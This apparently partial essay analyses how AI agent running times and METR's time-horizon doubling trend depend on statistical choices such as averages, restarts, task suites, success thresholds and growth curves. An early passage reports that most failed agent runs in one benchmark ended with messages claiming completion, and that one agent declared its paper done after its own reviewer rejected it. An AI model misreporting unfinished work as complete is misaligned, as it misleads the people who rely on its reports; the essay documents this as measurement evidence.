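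The agent is equally capable in all these cases. Two evaluators could report means of 3.08 hours and 1.41 hours for the same system because they used different stopping rules.

Computer scientists found that restarts help search algorithms that make random choices, because an unlucky early choice can trap a run for a very long time. Lorenz cites work by Gomes and Selman, who found running times with a Pareto-like tail. Restarting can give such an algorithm a finite expected time even when the original mean is infinite. Luby and colleagues proved that restarting after a fixed time limit is the best strategy if the distribution is known. They also devised a schedule of slowly increasing limits for unknown distributions, which takes longer than the best strategy by at most a logarithmic factor.

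Lognormal fits are common in this older field. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reviews several fits to the running times of programs that solve logic problems. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) used 80 years of processor time to examine one family of such programs, and its statistical tests support a lognormal distribution. The data on AI agents above include nothing comparable.

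Restarts help only if the distribution is broad. Lorenz shows that they always help when the mean is more than twice the median, which for a lognormal means a sigma above 1.18. When sigma is below about 0.8, the gain is marginal. Bai and colleagues' average ratio implies a sigma of 0.33, so routine restarts would not save money on a typical SWE-bench problem. They might on the few problems where costs vary 30-fold.

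The larger sigmas from *FrontierChallenge* don't show that restarts would work either, because much of that spread may come from differences between tasks. Suppose sigma is 1.5 across tasks, but each task takes the same time in every run. Half the tasks then need more than an hour, and an agent that restarts every hour will never finish them. The figure of 1.41 hours holds only if runs are independent, but earlier results show that an agent's runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

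Someone also has to recognise when a run has succeeded. The older search algorithms can check their own solutions, but agents are less dependable at this. In *FrontierChallenge*, 75.5% of the failed runs in Claude Code ended with a message worded as if the task were complete.

Limits on run length can strongly affect benchmark results. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents summarise clinical evidence, allowed 40 messages per run. On the 24 items where at least one agent had reached that limit, the model muse-glimmer needed 80 messages to score 0.569, about what nemotron-3.5-super had scored with 40. On the other 16 items, muse-glimmer was already ahead. *EvidenceAgentBench* concludes that the ranking depends on the message budget and is not a property of the models.

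Agents can also stop too early on their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents finished their projects with over half of their API budgets unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A short running time may therefore mean that the agent chose to give up.

### What a long-task evaluation should report

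Readers could interpret running times and costs much more easily if evaluators published the following:

- The number of tasks and the number of runs on each. If the evaluator decides how many runs to do as results come in, the report should state the rule. AISI's optstop tool, for example, continues where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise enough.
- The median and the 90th percentile of running time, tokens and cost, with successes and failures shown separately. If a percentile lies beyond the limit, the report should say "more than 8 hours" instead of giving a number.
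- The success rate at several budgets. For an earlier simulated network, AISI plotted the average number of attack steps completed against tokens spent, with the range across runs and the number of runs behind each part of the curve. Some models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. The report should also say what limit the agent worked under, since agents may behave differently with more room. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), raising a step limit cut the share of wrong answers within a two-call budget from 38% to 10%, but 38% of runs then exceeded that budget.
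- Every stopped run, with the reason and how the analysis counts it. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does this in a few lines: an output limit ended 23 of its 1,080 episodes, a time limit ended none, and the analysis keeps all of them as observed results.
- The mean cost with a confidence interval, if the question is about spending. The most useful version divides the total bill, including failed and stopped runs, by the number of successes. The interval should come from resampling tasks as well as runs, as METR's intervals for time horizons do.

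## Whether the growth trend survives a change of summary

METR's growth trend uses only the time horizons of successive models, not running times or costs. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

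METR summarises human times with geometric means and fitted curves, so the trend does not rely on an unstable sample mean. Another reasonable summary might still give a different growth rate, although a correction can change the length of a horizon a great deal without changing how fast it grows.

### What a different average does to the trend

Suppose METR replaced the geometric mean of each task's human times with the arithmetic mean. If the times are lognormal, every task length t is multiplied by

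c = exp(sigma²/2)

When sigma is the same for every task, c is too, so every refitted horizon is c × h. The growth trend is a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon:

ln(h) = a + b × date

The doubling time is ln(2)/b. Multiplying every horizon by c adds ln(c) to the intercept a but doesn't change the slope b, so the doubling time stays the same. With a sigma of 0.78, c is 1.36, so this level shift makes every horizon 36% longer and leaves the doubling time at 3.6 months.

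A level shift changes the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. Raising the trend line by a factor of 1.36 adds 0.44 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months the line reaches any given horizon 1.6 months earlier. The same error moves the date less when growth is faster. An error of a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months when horizons double every seven months and 12 months when they double every 3.6.

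The doubling time changes if sigma depends on task length. Suppose

sigma²/2 = c₀ + k × ln(t)

where k is how much sigma²/2 rises for each unit of log length. Taking the arithmetic mean then turns a length t into a new length given by

ln(new length) = c₀ + (1 + k) × ln(t)

The horizon is a point on the same scale, so it moves in the same way. The slope of the trend is multiplied by 1 + k, and therefore

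new doubling time = old doubling time / (1 + k)

For example, suppose sigma² rises from 0.3 for one-minute tasks to 1.5 for 16-hour tasks (sigma from 0.55 to 1.22). Then k is half the increase in sigma², 0.6, divided by the natural logarithm of the 960-fold range in task length, 6.87. This gives k = 0.087, which shortens a doubling time of 3.6 months to 3.3 months. A one-minute horizon would be 16% longer with arithmetic means than with geometric means, and a 16-hour horizon would be 112% longer.

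Sigma could also fall as tasks get longer, which would happen if long tasks were chains of independent stages. If sigma fell from 0.78 for one-hour tasks to 0.32 for eight-hour tasks, k would be −0.12 in that range, and the doubling time would lengthen to 4.1 months. METR's data show no clear change in spread with task length, although the loss of slow attempts could be hiding one.

A much larger effect would need implausible spreads. Using the arithmetic mean would double the doubling time only if k were −0.5, which would require sigma² to fall by 6.9 between one-minute and 16-hour tasks. Sigma would then be at least 2.6 for one-minute tasks, more than three times METR's estimate.

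In METR's data, replacing geometric means with arithmetic means would probably slow the trend very slightly. The times would stay the same for tasks with only one successful attempt, where the two means are equal, and for tasks timed by an expert's estimate. Those tasks are concentrated among the longest ones. If the change raised the times of one-minute tasks by 25% and left 16-hour tasks alone, the doubling time would go from 3.6 to 3.7 months.

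The formula applies to any correction of task lengths. If the correction's multiplier is F times as large for the longest tasks as for the shortest, k is ln(F) divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. A correction affects growth only if it scales long and short tasks differently, and the effect of that difference is spread over the whole range.

### What the reanalyses found

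Analysts have made several changes of this kind to METR's data. The table lists their effects on horizons and on the doubling time separately, and its first two rows are the calculations above.

| Change | Effect on horizons | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic means, sigma 0.78 throughout | 36% longer | None |
| Arithmetic means, sigma² rising from 0.3 to 1.5 | 16% longer at 1 minute, 112% longer at 16 hours | 8% shorter |
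| Uncertainty in human times (ErnestScribbler) | Intervals 14% wider | Less than 10% |
| Systematic error the size of the spread between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Less than 10% |
| Counting failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28% to 47% longer | Less than 10% |
| Second task suite, models since 2023 (METR) | From 57% shorter to 55% longer | 165 days to 131 |
| Second task suite, models since 2024 (METR) | From 7% to 55% longer (five models) | 109 days to 89 |

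ErnestScribbler published his reanalysis nine days after METR's November report. He carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and then to the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. A doubling time of 3.6 months would therefore stay between roughly 3.2 and 4.0 months.

This roughly matches the formula's prediction. An error that multiplies every human time by 2.3 shifts the whole trend by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress, without changing its slope. Counting failed attempts raises some horizons by 28% and others by 47%, so it could change the slope slightly. Even if the smallest increase belonged to a model with a 3.5-minute horizon and the largest to one with a 12-hour horizon, k would be 0.026, and the doubling time would change by less than 3%.

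He could not test whether METR assigns stronger baseliners to harder tasks. Unlike the errors in the table, this bias would by its nature grow with task length. If baseliners on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast relative to a typical professional as those on one-minute tasks, correcting for the difference would shorten the doubling time from 3.6 to 3.3 months. If the whole difference arose between one hour and 16 hours, the range of most recent progress, the doubling time in that range would fall to 2.9 months.

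The bias would therefore make METR's trend too slow. To settle this, an analyst would need to know who attempted which task, because the same people's times on easier tasks would show how fast they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for this data. But few of the longest tasks have any measured human times. The rest have experts' estimates, which depend on whether the experts had a strong or a typical professional in mind.

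### A new set of tasks

The largest documented change to the doubling time came from changing the tasks. When METR moved from its first task suite to its second in January 2026, it kept 155 tasks, 53 of them in altered form, and added 73 new ones. It published horizons on both suites for seven models.

| Model | First suite, minutes | Second suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
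| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The short horizons fell and the long ones rose, so the change tilted the trend rather than shifting its level. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these changes, against the logarithms of the old horizons, has a slope of 0.26. With k set to that slope, the first suite's doubling time would fall from 165 days to 131, which is exactly what METR found. The exact match is luck, since the two trends include some models that are not in the table, but the tilt is large enough to account for the whole difference.

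The doubling time on the second suite is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, although METR describes progress as 20% more rapid.

METR changed the software that runs its agents at the same time, but this explains little of the change in horizons. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, their horizons differed by at most three minutes. It attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so each suite measures growth on a slightly different kind of work.

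The new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the 95% interval for the old one, 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but about two thirds of the tasks in the second suite also appear in the first. This overlap should make the two estimates closer than independent ones, so the new estimate's falling inside the interval is weaker evidence that the trend is unchanged than it would be if all the tasks were new.

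The choice of starting date matters more than the choice of suite. On METR's second suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. When METR uses first-suite results for the older models, the doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, the same as before. The new tasks hardly changed this longer trend because the model they lowered, GPT-4, lies well inside the period, where lowering a point affects the trend's curvature more than its slope. The trend did become slightly less straight.

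Changing the type of average alters the doubling time by much less than the difference between 196 days and 89 days. When two people quote different doubling times for METR's data, they have most likely used different periods.

A change of task suite can also cause a jump in a series of horizons, so a growth rate is only safe to estimate from models measured on the same tasks. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than the reported doubling time of 3.6 months. But the two horizons were measured on different tasks. If the new tasks gave horizons shorter by a factor of 1.7, that alone would explain the gap, and GPT-5's horizon changed by almost as much when the suite last changed.

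In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so the finding of exponential growth generalizes much better than the 27-hour figure.

### Success rates other than 50%

The choice of a 50% success rate is another part of the summary that an analyst could change. On METR's curve, the logarithm of the 80% horizon is

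ln(80% horizon) = ln(h) − ln(4)/beta

If beta is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

On its measurements page, METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, and it expects similar trends at higher success rates. But this similarity is not independent support for the growth trend because, as Kwa acknowledges in a note for METR, the 80% horizon partly repeats the information in the 50% horizon.

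The 50% and 80% horizons have also diverged in recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over that time, the 50% horizon grew from about one hour to 12 hours, doubling every 97 days. The 80% horizon grew from about 15 minutes to 70 minutes, doubling every 156 days. The 15-minute figure comes from the first suite, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon barely differed between suites, so the comparison is probably fair.

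METR's standard method gives a slower 80% trend for these two models, but this doesn't show that reliable performance is improving much more slowly. The beta for Opus 4.6 is low partly because a few failures on trivial tasks and errors in task lengths flatten its curve. The shared-slope version of METR's model, which predicts better, can't show a difference because it makes the two doubling times equal by construction.

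*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes a more radical alternative, which replaces fixed success rates with a comparison to people, whose success rate also falls as tasks get longer. It argues that a fixed rate is a higher standard than people meet on long tasks, so using one probably understates the rate of AI progress.

A human-relative horizon can be defined as the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to the human rate. Suppose the AI has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a beta of 0.8, while people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, as METR's baseliners did, and a beta of 0.6. Their success curves cross at 18 minutes. If the AI's 50% horizon rises by a fifth, to 72 minutes, the human-relative horizon roughly doubles, to 37 minutes.

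In general, with A for the AI and H for people,

ln(crossing) = (beta_A × ln(h_A) − beta_H × ln(h_H)) / (beta_A − beta_H)

The growth rate of the AI's 50% horizon is multiplied by beta_A / (beta_A − beta_H), which is 4 in this example. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 0.9 months. As the two slopes approach each other, the crossing point moves towards infinity or zero, which can produce a horizon of hundreds of billions of minutes. If the slopes are equal and the AI is ahead, there is no crossing point.

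So the published doubling time stays about the same when a change of summary multiplies all horizons by nearly the same factor, but this change does not. The doubling time also depends heavily on the human curve, which in METR's case reflects how soon paid contractors gave up. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* agrees that the current horizons are quite sensitive to the baseliners, but finds the projected date of human-level performance less so, since a stronger group of baseliners moves it from early 2026 to late 2026.

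### Equal multiples and unequal gains

A constant doubling time suggests steady progress only if each doubling is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian's spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so difficulty barely rises over that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

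This matters for the history of the trend because the best models were in the flat region during 2023 and much of 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubling inside the region takes a fifth as much improvement as one outside it. On METR's second suite, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 4.1 doublings in 23 months. Three of those were inside the flat region, so the whole gain would have taken only as much improvement as about 1.6 doublings outside it. The next 3.6 doublings, up to Opus 4.6, took 11 months and were all outside the region.

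| Period | Doublings per month of the horizon | Ordinary doublings per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Progress sped up between the two periods by a factor of 1.8 when measured by the horizon and about 4.5 when measured by difficulty. The 4.5 figure depends on the assumed fifth, but any flat region pushes the factor in the same direction.

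Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth; their result concerns what it means. They note that they did not use release dates to fit their model, so the pattern over time is an observation. Their result has little bearing on the current doubling time, because today's best models have time horizons far above 30 minutes, and in that range the spline and METR's logarithmic scale nearly agree. But for a trend that starts in 2023, the flat region is a good reason not to read a straight line as a constant rate of improvement.

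### How much a few long tasks can move the trend

As models approach the limit of the longest tasks in METR's suite, errors now affect some models' results more than others. For example, the coding mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had distorted the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. A correction that mainly affects the newest models changes the estimated growth rate of the horizons as well as their level.

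Before METR expanded the suite, critics objected that it had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place, and that those between two and four hours were mostly about cybersecurity. A company that trained its models heavily on cybersecurity exercises could lengthen their horizons without making them much better at other work.

Results on 14 tasks alone give only a rough estimate of a model's 50% horizon. If a model always passes half of such tasks and always fails the rest, the standard error of its success rate on 14 of them is 13 percentage points. Near the middle of a curve with a beta of 0.8, the success rate falls by about 20 points for each unit of log time, so an error of 13 points moves the 50% horizon by a factor of almost two. METR's fit is more precise because it uses tasks of all lengths, but the extra precision comes from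 assuming the curve has the right shape.

The margin is wide for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range represents 13 months of progress. According to Cotra, the suite contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. The model could clearly do some very long tasks, but there were too few of them in the suite to determine where its success rate crosses 50%.

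Cotra's forecasts show how such an estimate can change expectations. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to her January forecast. That figure is for public models on different tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better, but it is a reason to be wary of revising a growth rate because of one model.

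One model has limited influence on a line fitted to many. METR's trend on the second suite began with 11 models, each among the best when it came out. The table assumes 11 models evenly spaced over 33 months, with horizons that double every 4.3 months. Correcting for noisy task lengths lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, so the table applies that reduction to the newest models in the series.

| Horizons lowered by 36% | Fitted doubling time |
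|---|---|
| None | 4.3 months |
| The last model | 4.5 months |
| The last three models | 4.7 months |

The same correction has a much larger effect when only two models are compared. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it lengthens the doubling time from 97 days to 118. The fitted trend is therefore fairly robust to mistakes about the newest models, but such mistakes can easily undermine claims that growth has just accelerated, because those claims usually rest on two or three points.

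### Growth curves that fit the past equally well

A doubling time is a summary that assumes exponential growth. Moss tested that assumption in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. In his item-response model, an AI system's ability is a function of its release date. If that function is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, the doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's own figure for AI models since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months, so a quite different statistical model of the same data gives the same growth rate.

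The agreement holds even though his 80% horizons differ greatly from METR's. He describes the gap between his typical and average versions of the 80% horizon as a level shift that moves forecasts by no more than about a year. That is roughly right for accelerating growth, but with exponential growth his own forecasts move by 20 months, as expected for a factor of about 25 at 4.3 months per doubling.

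Moss then fitted three other curves. A quadratic accelerates steadily, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. To compare how well all four curves predict, he scored each by the logarithm of the probability it gave to observations left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the curves' predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. The curves differ far more in their forecasts of when the horizon will reach one month and 125 years, the latter a threshold associated with AI Futures' forecasts of fully automated coding.

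| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

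The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. The thresholds, one month and 125 years, differ by a factor of 1,500, or 10.6 doublings. The exponential curve takes 46 months to go from the first to the second, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic curve takes 25 months, with an average doubling time of 2.4 months. The exponential and quadratic curves fit the data from models released so far about equally well.

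Each interval in the table is calculated as if human times were exact and its curve were the right one, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. That uncertainty is at least as large, since the average dates for the 125-year horizon are two and a half years apart between the exponential and the quadratic.

Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date reproduced his starting assumption, so the data contained no information about it. When he fitted a power law, he found no support for growth slower than exponential. These results leave open whether growth is exponential or faster, and whether it will level off later.

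METR defends the exponential trend on its page of measurements. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because growth in the horizons has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

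These are good reasons to report a doubling time, but they don't answer Moss's argument. METR's comparison ends in March 2025, and Moss's quadratic accelerates much more gently than a hyperbola. Also, if small differences in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere, the data can't rule out a ceiling.

Kwa made a stronger reply in the discussion under Moss's post. METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa expected the alternatives to fit that longer record poorly. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss added the older models and found much the same result, with scores that differed by at most about 3 points. Models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved more slowly, which puts a visible bend in the data, and all four curves fit that bend poorly. Moss thinks two straight lines meeting around the release of OpenAI's o1 would look better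 than a single one, but he did not fit them.

If the growth trend bent once, from a seven-month doubling time to a shorter one, the newer rate is the best guide to the next few years. If growth is accelerating smoothly, every published doubling time is already too long. Nguyen and Fithian's flat region complicates this further, since it changes how much progress the horizons on either side of the bend represent.

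METR's November figure of 3.6 months may not reflect acceleration, because the new tasks could account for its whole difference from 4.3 months. The figure is 16% shorter and falls just below Moss's interval, but replacing the first task suite with the second shortened the doubling time by 21% for models since 2023. To tell the curves apart, METR would need to measure several generations of models on one set of tasks that are long enough for all of them.
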